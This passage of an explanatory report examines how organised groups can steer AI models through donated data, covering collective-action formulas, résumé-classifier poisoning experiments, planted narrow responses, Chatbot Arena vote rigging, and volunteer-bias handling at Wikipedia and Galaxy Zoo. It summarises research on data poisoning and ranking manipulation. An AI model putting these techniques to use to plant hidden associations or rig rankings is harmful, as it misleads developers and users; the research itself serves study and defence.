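The charge that a small group is shaping everyone's model applies to Anthropic too. Its staff decided what Claude's constitution says, and far more people will use Claude than will read the advocates' documents. But Anthropic publishes the constitution and answers for how Claude behaves, so critics know its aims and whom to blame. If a developer quietly accepted an outside collection, users would not know who wrote it or why. Brazilek and Tidmarsh themselves call for developers to audit their pretraining data and disclose such additions, and for a wider range of people to help decide which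 values go in.

They also point out that the same technique can be used to teach undesirable values. A livestock association could use the same template to produce 3,000 reports in which helpful AI systems respect farming traditions. A developer that had accepted the animal advocates' documents because models neglect their subject would need a good reason to reject the association's.

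## How large must an organised group be to change a model?

How large a group must be depends mostly on how much other data covers the same subject. A few dozen people may be able to decide how a model responds to something that almost never appears in its training data. To change how it responds to something common, a group has to contribute enough data to outweigh many ordinary examples. Most of the evidence comes from theory, small classifiers and simulated votes.

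### Giving data as a form of pressure

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines data leverage as the power people have over technology companies because the companies' products depend on the public's data. The paper describes three ways to use this power. In a data strike, people withhold or delete data. In data poisoning, they supply data meant to make a system worse. In conscious data contribution, they give data to an organisation they support, usually a competitor of the company they want to influence.

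A small group usually achieves more by donating data than by withholding it, because each extra example helps a system less than the one before. Suppose a system's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of contributors. If 10,000 people leave a company with a million contributors, its error rate rises by about 0.5%. If they join a competitor with 10,000, the competitor's error rate falls by 29%. In simulations by Vincent and Hecht (2021), a small competitor could in some cases get 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance if 20% of users gave it their data.

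These simulations measured a product's performance, not its values. But the same reasoning suggests that volunteers would have more influence over a small open model than over ChatGPT, though far fewer people would use the small model. Contributors can also specialise. Vincent and Li's team give the example of organisers recruiting comedy fans to improve a film recommender's comedy suggestions.

### A formula for the size of the group

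In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group must be to change a classifier, a model that gives each input a label. They study a collective, a group whose members coordinate the data they supply. Members add a feature, called a signal, to their data and attach the label they want. They succeed if the trained classifier then gives that label to other inputs with the signal.

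An organised group needs few people if its signal is rare in other people's data. Suppose a million outsiders supply one example each, and 100 of those examples contain the signal, 75 with another label and 25 with the label the group wants. The group can reverse that majority by adding 51 examples that pair the signal with the label it wants. If 100,000 of the outsiders' examples contained the signal, with the same 75–25 split, the group would need more than 50,000.

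The theorem extends this to signals that take many forms. For a classifier that makes the best possible use of its data,

success rate ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α

Here α (alpha) is the group's share of the data, so (1 − α) / α is the number of outsiders per member. ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ (delta) is the largest lead that any other label has over the group's label in ordinary data that contains the signal. In the counting example, it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

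Suppose Δ is 0.5, one ordinary example in 10,000 contains the signal, and the group supplies 0.1% of the data. There are then 999 outsiders per member, and the guaranteed success rate is 1 − 0.5 × 0.0001 × 999, or about 95%. For more common signals, the group has to be much larger to get the same guarantee:

| Ordinary data that already contains the signal | Group's share of the data for a 95% guarantee |
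|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |

These sizes are sufficient, but smaller groups may also succeed. In the counting example, the group could reverse the majority on the common signal with about 5% of the data, not 50%. The theorem requires more because it also covers cases where the group has few examples of some forms of the signal.

Real classifiers don't make perfect use of their data, which weakens the guarantee. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) replaces Δ with ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε) for a classifier that falls short of the best one by ε. If ε is 0.1, the 95% in the example drops to 93%. Hardt and colleagues corrected their treatment of ε in a 2024 revision.

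### Testing the theory on résumés

Hardt's team tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing site. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tag each résumé with IT skills. Members of the simulated group added a rare character to their résumés and changed the tag. The group could control the classifier's output by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or 0.5%.

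Groups that could change only the text did much worse. To get their tag onto the classifier's list, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had it, or 1% to 5% of the dataset. Even then, they couldn't reliably make it the classifier's first choice. People who donate transcripts are in a similar position, since they supply the situation but not the reply. Volunteers who write replies or rank answers have more control, because they supply the equivalent of the tag.

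The text-only groups became much better at controlling the first choice when the researchers gave random tags to a small share of the other résumés. A group may therefore have more influence on subjects where the rest of the data is inconsistent.

Even a small group can be hard to recruit. Hardt and colleagues suppose that each member gets a benefit equal to the group's success rate but loses c by taking part, and that people who stay out still get a share γ (gamma) of the benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if the success rate is above c / (1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the success rate must be above 40%.

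But someone who wants chatbots to show more concern for animals gets the same change whether or not they helped. In that case γ is 1, and joining never leaves them better off. Those who contribute anyway will mostly care deeply about the cause or enjoy the work, so they will probably hold stronger views than people who agree with them but don't contribute.

### When several groups act at once

Opponents of a campaign can organise too, and supply data of their own. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, add a penalty for this kind of competition to Hardt's formula. With an ideal classifier, the penalty is

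overlap × (combined share of groups that want a different label) / (the group's own share)

The overlap is how often the other groups' data contains the group's signal. Suppose two groups each supply 1% of the data and want different labels, and half of each group's data contains the other's signal. The penalty is 0.5 × 1% / 1%, or 0.5, which would lower a guaranteed success rate of about 95% to about 45%. If both groups wanted the same label, there would be no penalty.

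*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of equal size. Groups that attach the same label to the same signal count as one large group. Groups that work on unrelated signals each have only their own strength, so a movement that splits into four equal campaigns leaves each with a quarter of the total. Groups that attach different labels to the same signal cancel each other out, and none has any guarantee of success.

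The researchers also trained classifiers on synthetic data and US census data that two groups had edited. The formula's guarantee held in 118 of 120 comparisons, but in more than a quarter of the set-ups it was too weak to rule out any outcome.

Their analysis also explains why removing an association is harder than planting one. A group can plant an association using a signal that almost no other data contains, but removing one requires outweighing all the ordinary data that supports it. Advocates who want a model to stop treating animals as products face the harder task.

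Groups can also obstruct each other by accident. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) had two groups try to influence the résumé classifier. In some cases, groups that succeeded nearly every time on their own succeeded only about 25% of the time when both acted at once. One pair interfered with each other even though they used different rare characters and wanted different labels, because the software that splits text into tokens treated the two characters as identical. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed.

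In the same team's experiments with a film recommender, one group tried to promote some films while another tried to demote others. They hindered each other, even though the researchers had chosen groups with very different tastes.

A developer can't rely on opposing groups to balance each other. Two campaigns cancel out only if they are about equally large and well organised, and on many subjects only one side will have a campaign.

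### When members make mistakes

Hardt's theory assumes that every member follows the strategy perfectly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with members who sometimes used the wrong character and a random label. For a group making up 0.5% of the data, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to just under 60% at the highest error rates, where up to half of the members made mistakes.

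A group of that size in which 40% of members made mistakes did worse than a group half as large in which 10% did. The larger group still had more members who did everything right (0.3% of the data, compared with 0.225%), so the other members' mistakes must have done active harm. Groups of this size lost much less when members used the wrong character but the right label.

Adding a character to a résumé is also far simpler than promoting a value. Volunteers who all want a chatbot to be "more compassionate" may disagree about whether it should bring up animal suffering when someone asks for a recipe, and their ratings would then partly cancel out. A campaign with a narrow demand is easier to coordinate, so it may influence a model more than a larger campaign with a broad goal.

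### What carries over to language models

None of these experiments used a large language model that writes its own answers instead of choosing from a short list of labels, as a classifier does. Developers therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how many volunteers could change a chatbot. A chatbot's developer also combines data from many sources, filters it and trains the model in several stages, and any of these steps can weaken or reverse a group's effect.

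The principle that a group's examples compete with the rest of the data on the same subject probably does carry over. It would explain why the model in the trading-ship experiment turned towards profit when only 2% of the examples were contrary. The other 98% were consistent with either aim, so they offered almost no competition.

In 2025, Anthropic and partner organisations reported that a small, roughly fixed number of documents can teach a language model a narrow response, whatever the model's size. Hardt's formula may explain this result. If a signal appears nowhere else in the training data, ξ is zero, and adding ordinary data adds no competing examples.

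Broad values are different because the number of competing examples grows with the dataset. Questions of honesty, for example, come up in a large share of conversations. In the counting example, a group needed more than 50,000 examples to reverse a pattern found in 10% of a million examples. For a pattern in 10% of a billion, it would need more than 50 million. Developers also test and train for honesty directly, but may never come across a narrow planted response.

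Many values that advocates care about fall between these extremes. For example, few conversations are about the treatment of farmed fish, so a small group could plausibly change how a model discusses it. The experiments with animal-welfare documents are consistent with this, though later training removed much of the gain.

The size of the dataset also matters. For the models Tice's team trained, 0.5% of the text was about 2.75 billion tokens. But 0.5% of Meta's Community Alignment dataset is only about 1,170 comparisons, which 60 people could supply by making 20 each. Whatever the true threshold is, an organised group can reach it much more easily in a small set of ratings than in pretraining.

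### Chatbot Arena: open voting under pressure

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. A high rank brings a company publicity and customers, so companies and their supporters have a reason to cheat.

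*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports simulations of an attacker who can usually recognise a favoured model from its answers. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, even though it already had about 20,000 votes. But voters can't choose which models they see, so the attacker would need to ask about 45,000 questions to cast those 696 votes.

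*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach. Because all the models' scores depend on one another, votes between two other models can also help a group's preferred model. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank.

Such a small number of votes can matter because neighbouring models are often almost tied. Suppose one model has beaten another by 10,050 votes to 9,950. Another 101 votes for the loser would reverse their order but raise the loser's share of the votes only from 49.75% to just over 50%. If a developer trained a reward model on two answers with the same vote counts, the extra votes would change the gap between the answers' scores by about 0.01. The studies show that a small group can change a close ranking, which is much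 easier than changing a model's values.

Both teams warned Chatbot Arena in 2024. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It also discarded votes on answers that revealed a model's name. After the first warning, its operators worked with the researchers on further defences, including logins and tests to tell people from bots. The researchers concluded that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. In January 2025 the site's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

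*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings of this kind are still vulnerable. In a public dataset of about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes, adding rigged votes equal to less than 2% of the total could move many models up two or three places. Adding 10% moved some models up by as many as 20 places. The tests used stored data, so they don't show how many rigged votes would get past the site's defences.

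Fleisig and colleagues also found that a group can raise a model's rank without voting dishonestly or recognising which answers are the model's. Its members only have to ask the kinds of questions the model handles well, such as questions in a particular language, and vote for the better answer. Logins and bot checks don't prevent this, because the voters are real people giving their honest opinions. The ranking could change just as much without a campaign if Chatbot Arena became popular among speakers of one language, and the votes alone wouldn't show whether the change was deliberate.

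## How do Wikipedia and citizen science deal with biased volunteers?

Wikipedia has relied on volunteer editors since 2001. In 2007 Galaxy Zoo, a citizen science project (research in which the public does part of the work), began asking people to sort galaxies by shape. Like donation programmes, both depend on volunteers, some of whom are careless or want to promote a cause. Wikipedia deals with them mainly by making them argue in public, while Galaxy Zoo collects many votes on each galaxy and gives less weight to unreliable voters.

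### How Wikipedia settles disagreements

Wikipedia has one article on each topic, so someone who wants to change its article on climate change has to deal with editors who disagree. Every article has a talk page where editors debate changes, and the full history of edits is public. Two groups of data donors, by contrast, can send a developer opposite ratings without ever meeting.

Editors often appeal to shared rules in these debates. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) found that editors most often cited the policies on a neutral point of view and against original research. Other guidelines call for citing sources and avoiding or disclosing conflicts of interest. These rules shift many arguments from who is right to what published sources say.

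If debate fails, administrators can undo edits, lock a page or ban an editor. For example, they locked an article about a far-right politician because people kept vandalising it. But these powers don't guarantee a neutral result. Some editors told Shi's team about people who had tried alone to correct articles maintained by a like-minded group. Those conflicts were more bitter and often ended in bans.

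### Do political opponents write better articles?

Shi and colleagues analysed about 230,000 articles on politics, social issues and science, using edits made up to December 2016. They estimated each editor's politics from how much text the person had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. They called an article's editors polarised if these estimates varied widely.

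Articles with more polarised editors tended to be better, especially on politics. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for the other two subjects. But one unit is a very large rise, since the variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A rise of 0.04 would increase the odds for a political article by about 12%.

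Polarised groups of editors had longer and less hostile debates, cited Wikipedia's policies more often, and kept to a narrower range of subjects. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, likewise treats political disagreement among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength.

A developer can't conclude that putting political opponents together would improve a dataset. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to work with their opponents may be unusual. Also, the software that graded the articles' quality doesn't measure political slant, so a highly graded article could still favour one side.

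### How much slant remains

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared the slant of 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with that of *Encyclopædia Britannica* articles on the same topics, all downloaded on 8 June 2012. They measured slant by counting phrases that one party's politicians use more than the other's, such as "death tax" instead of "estate tax". They defined bias as the size of the slant in either direction.

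Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned towards the Democrats, but Wikipedia leaned further and was more biased. Much of the difference came from length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, and per word Wikipedia was slightly less biased.

Wikipedia articles with more revisions were less biased, but the effect was small. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a 0.01 decrease in bias, while doubling the length was associated with a 0.02 increase. By these estimates, an article that doubles in length needs four times as many revisions for its bias to stay the same. The average article had 1,924 revisions, which Greenstein and Zhu say was not enough to remove its bias.

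The researchers compared different articles on a single day, so they couldn't show that revision had made any particular article more neutral. In an earlier study, described in *Ideological bias on Wikipedia*, they concluded that revision had changed articles' slant very little, and that Wikipedia's average had become more balanced mainly because newer articles contained opposing views. Donated data could follow the same pattern. A dataset that one campaign had tilted would then stay tilted until the campaign's opponents contributed too.

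### Wikibench: editors label data for AI

Wikipedia's editors use AI tools to find damaging edits, and they need examples labelled by people to judge how well these tools work. In an older system, Wikilabels, each example got its label from a single editor. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a replacement, *Wikibench*, that works more like Wikipedia.

With Wikibench, a Wikipedia editor checking recent changes can label an edit as damaging or not, judge whether its author meant well, and say how confident they are. Only that editor can change this individual label. Each labelled edit also has a shared primary label, which starts as the first editor's judgement and which any editor can change. The primary label isn't set by majority vote, because of Wikipedia's principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion". When someone changes it, Wikibench notifies the people who labelled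 the edit earlier. All labels are public, and editors can also debate what "damaging" should mean and which edits belong in the dataset.

Twelve editors tried Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits, 57% of which received labels from at least two people. Kuo's team offered each editor $150, which some declined. Five other editors then discussed 33 edits on which Wikibench and Wikilabels disagreed, without seeing either system's labels. Their conclusions matched Wikibench's labels more often than Wikilabels'. The sample is small, and Kuo's team asked participants to join at least three discussions a day, so the study doesn't show that unpaid volunteers would keep this up for long.

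Wikibench's labels also changed which AI tool looked better. The older tool, ORES, was trained on editors' explicit judgements, while the newer Revert-Risk was trained on which edits people later undid. Revert-Risk's developers found that it predicted these reversals better than ORES in almost every test. But on Wikibench's labels for damage, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

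In one case on Wikipedia, an editor was removing vandalism and the vandal kept undoing the repair. Revert-Risk flagged the repair as harmful because it resembled edits that people undo. A developer who trains a model on users' clicks can make the same kind of mistake, as Meta's researchers did when their model learned to say goodbye because users responded with hearts.

Recording editors' confidence helps to explain why they disagree. If they are unsure, the example is probably ambiguous, but if they are confident, they probably have different standards. For example, some editors thought that splitting a link in two broke a style guideline, while others thought it made the article easier to read. A developer who collected ratings of chatbot answers could also ask donors how confident they are, to avoid mistaking a moral disagreement for carelessness.

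### Galaxy Zoo: many votes on every galaxy

Galaxy Zoo asked volunteers whether a galaxy was elliptical or spiral, and which way any spiral arms turned. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, describe how more than 100,000 people classified nearly 900,000 galaxies. Before starting, volunteers had to correctly classify more than 11 of 15 galaxies that the team had already classified. The team deliberately made this test easy, but it kept out people who hadn't understood the task.

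The project's main protection was having about 38 people classify each galaxy, so one careless vote made little difference. The researchers counted only one vote per person per galaxy and discarded 36 accounts that had repeatedly classified the same images. For their more reliable catalogue, they kept only galaxies on which at least 80% of the votes agreed. In most comparisons, the results matched professional astronomers' more than 90% of the time. The volunteers disagreed with one astronomer's catalogue about which way ten spirals turned, and the catalogue was wrong about all ten.

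Volunteers also couldn't choose which galaxies to classify. By November 2007, about 85,000 people had given each galaxy roughly 39 votes, so 1,000 average volunteers would together have cast an average of about half a vote per galaxy. A group would have had little chance of changing the result for a particular galaxy.

For the project's second version, Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo 2*, weighted volunteers by how often they agreed with everyone else. Suppose 70% of voters choose answer A, 20% choose B and 10% choose C. A volunteer who chose A gets credit for the 70% who did the same, the 80% who also rejected B and the 90% who also rejected C. The average of these, 0.8, is the volunteer's consistency on that question. Someone who chose C gets only 0.4. The researchers averaged these scores over all of a volunteer's answers and set

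weight = (average consistency / 0.6)^8.5, up to a maximum of 1

They then recalculated the results with the new weights and repeated the process. About 95% of volunteers kept their full weight, and about 1% had less than a hundredth of a vote. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) reports that the largest effect came from a few people who marked nearly every image as a fault. That answer brings up the next image immediately, so these volunteers probably just wanted to look at galaxies.

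### When everyone makes the same mistake

Neither redundancy nor weighting helps if volunteers share a bias. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers reported more anticlockwise than clockwise spirals, although astronomers expect about equal numbers. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in a companion paper also called *Galaxy Zoo*, tested whether the excess was real by showing volunteers mirror images of some of the galaxies. A real excess would have switched to clockwise, but the volunteers still reported more anticlockwise spirals.

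The excess therefore came from the volunteers or the website, though Land's team couldn't tell which. When the team counted only random galaxies that passed the 80% test both before and after mirroring, it found 739 turning in each direction. *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding* (2016) later concluded that the bias was almost certainly human.

Developers can test ratings the same way. They could swap the order of two answers to see whether raters favour the first one, or swap the political parties in a question to see whether raters apply the same standard to both. These tests reveal inconsistent judgements, but they wouldn't detect a group that consistently prefers one set of values.

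### The Dawid-Skene method

Galaxy Zoo's weighting assumes that the consensus is usually right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more exact method, developed for medical records whose true answers nobody knew, that estimates the answers and each person's error rate together.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each label the same 100 galaxies as spiral or elliptical. The two shapes are equally common, and each volunteer is equally accurate on both.

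1. Take the majority's answer as correct. Ana agrees with it on 90 galaxies, Ben on 87 and Carl on 69, so their estimated accuracies are 90%, 87% and 69%.
2. Use these accuracies to reconsider each galaxy. Suppose Ana says spiral and the other two say elliptical. If the galaxy is elliptical, the chance of these votes is 0.10 × 0.87 × 0.69, or 0.060. If it is spiral, the chance is 0.90 × 0.13 × 0.31, or 0.036. The galaxy is therefore 62% likely to be elliptical.
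3. Recalculate everyone's accuracy, counting that galaxy as 62% elliptical and 38% spiral, and treating the others in the same way. Ana is now at 89%, Ben at 85% and Carl at 63%.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

From the fourth round on, the method favours Ana when the other two outvote her. The estimates settle at 95% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Carl.

| How they voted | Galaxies | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, at the end |
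|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 46 | 99% | 99% |
| Carl disagrees with the others | 31 | 96% | 98% |
| Ben disagrees with the others | 13 | 75% | 88% |
| Ana disagrees with the others | 10 | 62% | 24% |

The method identifies Carl as often wrong without being given any correct answers. The full version also estimates how common each answer is and uses separate error rates for each answer, so it can detect that someone is good at spotting spirals but often mislabels ellipticals. If researchers already know some of the answers, they can start from those. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, started from 400 human labels and then combined the labels of two language models.

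*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method assumes people make their mistakes independently. An organised group breaks this assumption. If Ben and Carl had secretly agreed to give identical answers, the method would have treated their agreement as a sign of accuracy and lowered Ana's score.

### Why reliability weights fail on values

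Ibrahim and colleagues also note that some questions, such as judgements of art, have no objectively correct answer. The same is true of many questions about a model's values, and for these questions, reliability weights reduce people's influence simply because they disagree.

Suppose 100 careful volunteers compare chatbot answers to many questions about eating meat. The same 60 always prefer answers that treat it as acceptable, and the other 40 always prefer answers that mention animal suffering. With two options, a volunteer's consistency in Willett's formula is the share of people who chose the same one. The 60 therefore keep their full weight, while the weight of each of the other 40 falls to (0.4 / 0.6)^8.5, or about 0.03. One round of weighting turns the 60–40 split into 98–2. A reward model trained on the weighted votes would learn a gap in reward of about 3.9 between the two kinds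 of answer, compared with 0.41 without the weights.

The Dawid-Skene method would go further by estimating that the 40 are always wrong and counting their votes as evidence for the answers they reject.

A campaign could exploit this by recruiting 30 more people to the smaller side, which would then have 70 of the 130 votes, or 54%. Willett's weights would raise that share to 81% after one round and to nearly 100% after two. Lintott and colleagues warned that reweighting favours the majority opinion. They could check Galaxy Zoo's results against astronomers' classifications, but a developer has no equivalent check for the ethics of eating meat.

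Developers can still use these weights for factual parts of a donation, such as whether a citation exists. They can also use test questions with known answers to find people who click at random. For contested questions, they need a different rule, such as the one used by Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, which relies on approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

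### What a developer could borrow

Wikipedia's focus on sources is useful when a chatbot only has to describe a debate. If someone asks about assisted dying, the chatbot can explain the main positions and cite people who hold them, much as a Wikipedia article would. Sources can also show what farming does to cattle and what people think about it, but someone still has to decide whether the chatbot should bring up animal welfare with a person who only wanted a recipe.

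Random assignment is easier to copy. Developers could send donated conversations to other volunteers at random instead of letting donors both choose and rate them. A campaign would then struggle to control the ratings of any particular answer. It would still have its full share of the votes across a whole subject, so random assignment is less effective against broad bias.

Public revision may be the most useful practice to adopt, because it works even when a question has no correct answer. When editors change a label and explain why, others who disagree can reply, and a developer can later read the argument. Most donation programmes offer nothing like this. Even OpenAssistant, which published its data, merged conflicting rankings automatically instead of asking volunteers to work out why they disagreed.

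Privacy limits how much donated data a developer can open to public revision. Donated chats often contain personal information, and few people would want strangers discussing theirs line by line. Public revision would work better for written principles, invented dilemmas and conversations that donors have agreed to publish.

It would also give more influence to people with time to argue. In Wikibench, a determined group could keep changing the primary labels until everyone else gave up. But the group couldn't alter other people's individual labels, so a developer could see how many people disagreed and whether the same few accounts had made most of the changes.

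## Who should speak for the public: donors, data cooperatives or random panels?

Careful volunteers can disagree about whether a chatbot should mention animal suffering, and there is no agreed answer to check their views against, so a developer has to decide whose views count. Donors can claim to speak for themselves. A data cooperative, an organisation that its members own or govern, can claim to speak for those members under rules they agreed to. A random panel, a group picked to resemble the population, can stand in for the public, including the many people who would never volunteer.

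Few people would dispute a donor's right to decide what happens to their own transcripts, or a cooperative's right to decide for its members. But neither right extends to deciding how a chatbot should answer other people, and a model's default answers reach everyone who uses it.

### How a data cooperative would work

Malchik and Feigenbaum (2022), in *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops*, propose a membership organisation, which they compare to a trade union, that gives its members software and technical support and could charge them dues. One user leaving has little effect on a company, but a co-op could coordinate thousands of people who withhold their data or give it to a company they prefer, two of the tactics that Vincent and Li's team call data leverage. The tool Malchik and Feigenbaum built only reorders a member's search results by labels, such as whether a page has a cookie banner.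 If enough members avoid pages with banners, publishers have a reason to drop them.

A co-op that wanted a say over a model's values would have to go further. Suppose 20,000 nurses pool their conversations with chatbots and elect a board. The members vote to share the data only with developers who agree to publish how their models handle questions about assisted dying. The board licenses the data to one developer for a year and divides the fee among the members or spends it on checking the results. If the developer breaks the agreement, the board refuses to supply the next year's data. This is its main sanction, because the old data can't easily be removed from a trained model, and it works only if the developer wants more data.

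Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes data cooperatives as one of several kinds of institution through which communities manage part of AI themselves instead of leaving it to companies or the state. Members control a data cooperative, much as they do a credit union. In a data trust, a trustee manages the data and must act in the interests of the people it came from.

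Garrido-Merchán sorts these institutions by what people share (data, computing power, models, knowledge and tests, or energy) and by how they govern it. To sort them by governance, he uses eight principles that Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics, drew from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations. They include clear rules about who belongs, monitoring, penalties that fit the offence, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Copying a dataset, unlike catching fish, leaves just as much for everyone else, but somebody still has to curate the dataset, host it and defend its licence, and others can benefit without helping.

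A co-op would find it hard to meet Ostrom's principle that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. The nurses could help change the rules for their own data, but patients, doctors and everyone else who asks the model about assisted dying would have no vote.

### Common Voice and the Mozilla Data Collective

The nearest working example is Mozilla's Common Voice project, whose volunteers have recorded more than 30,000 hours of speech in about 300 languages. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025) gives two figures for the number of contributors, over a million and 750,000.

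Mozilla released the recordings under CC0, a licence that lets anyone use them for anything. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026), some communities later began asking who benefits when AI companies use open data. Some still preferred open licences, while others wanted more control or payment.

Mozilla created the Mozilla Data Collective to offer those choices and formally launched it in November 2025. Communities can ask for credit, restrict their data to research or to one region, or charge for it. The existing recordings stay under CC0, as Mozilla told its volunteers, so contributors who have changed their minds can't attach new conditions to them.

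By May 2026, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets, including oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026). The Collective, by then a separate British company, had begun to roll out a feature that lets an organisation approve or refuse each request for its data. It introduced paid datasets on 30 July, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Resource*. If an organisation charges $1,000, the buyer pays $1,050 and the Collective keeps the extra $50. Mozilla has not announced a rule for how the organisation should share its $1,000 with the people whose voices or writing it sold.

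Writing a condition into a licence is much easier than enforcing it. In Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective*, the Collective's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, acknowledges that mechanisms for enforcing tailor-made terms don't exist yet and says the Collective is trying to build them. Its listed safeguards include watermarks and tags specific to each user. A tag could show who leaked a copy of the data, but it would be much less useful against a developer who secretly trains a model on the data, because that developer publishes no copy.

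The Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) also require organisations that share data to settle disputes under the agreement through individual arbitration and to give up class actions. That fits badly with the collective bargaining that Lewis-Jong told SiliconANGLE she wants to encourage.

Despite its name, the Collective is a social enterprise that Mozilla set up, not a cooperative. Each organisation decides about its own dataset, so the contributors don't pool their data and vote on common terms.

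No data cooperative appears to have bargained with a developer over a model's values. The Collective's contributors set terms for access, use and payment, and one of its main aims is to cover languages that AI companies neglect. Their data may still affect values a little, because a model trained on Cameroonian oral histories will also pick up some of the storytellers' outlook. But to make a model's behaviour a condition of licensing its data, a community would need a test that both sides accepted and a way to repeat it after every update.

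### Data altruism in the EU

Organisations that collect donated data can register as data altruism organisations under the EU's 2022 Data Governance Act. European law defines data altruism as sharing data voluntarily for purposes of general interest, with no reward beyond compensation for the costs of sharing it, as the Spanish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation explains in *Data Altruism Organisations*. To register, an organisation must be non-profit, report openly on its activities and funding, and let donors withdraw their consent, according to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal.

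Only one organisation had registered under the EU's data-altruism rules by May 2025, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025). The European Commission's register lists it as Datalog, a Barcelona association that gathers data about cities for research on subjects such as energy poverty and transport. Datalog doesn't try to influence AI models.

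The legal article *Data Altruism within the Framework of the European Data Governance Act* suggests that complicated rules may put organisations off, and the EU plans to simplify them. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, would abolish the requirements for a common rulebook, a standard European consent form and a national policy on data altruism in every member state. It would also replace the national registers with a single EU one and let governments fund data altruism organisations.

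The digital rights network EDRi, in *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* (2026), objects that the official label will mean little if organisations have fewer duties. It also complains that the reform's drafters never established why the existing system was used so little. The second criticism is hard to answer, since nobody can tell from a single registration whether the paperwork deterred organisations or they saw no benefit in registering.

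None of this is law yet. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027.

Another part of the same reform could matter more to cooperatives. The governments want the law to state that developers may process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many developers already do this, though its legality is disputed. A developer that can train on its own users' conversations without asking them has less reason to bargain with a cooperative that offers similar conversations. It might still bargain for data it can't get elsewhere, such as unpublished oral histories.

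### What three panels produced

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted more than 1,100 statements about how an AI should behave and cast over 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own list. They then trained one model on each list.

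The two models did about equally well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. The one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as disability and religion. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. These results are evidence that a panel can change how a model behaves, although the experiment didn't compare the panel with volunteers. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

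For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, to judge answers instead of writing principles. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people could reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

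OpenAI then had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

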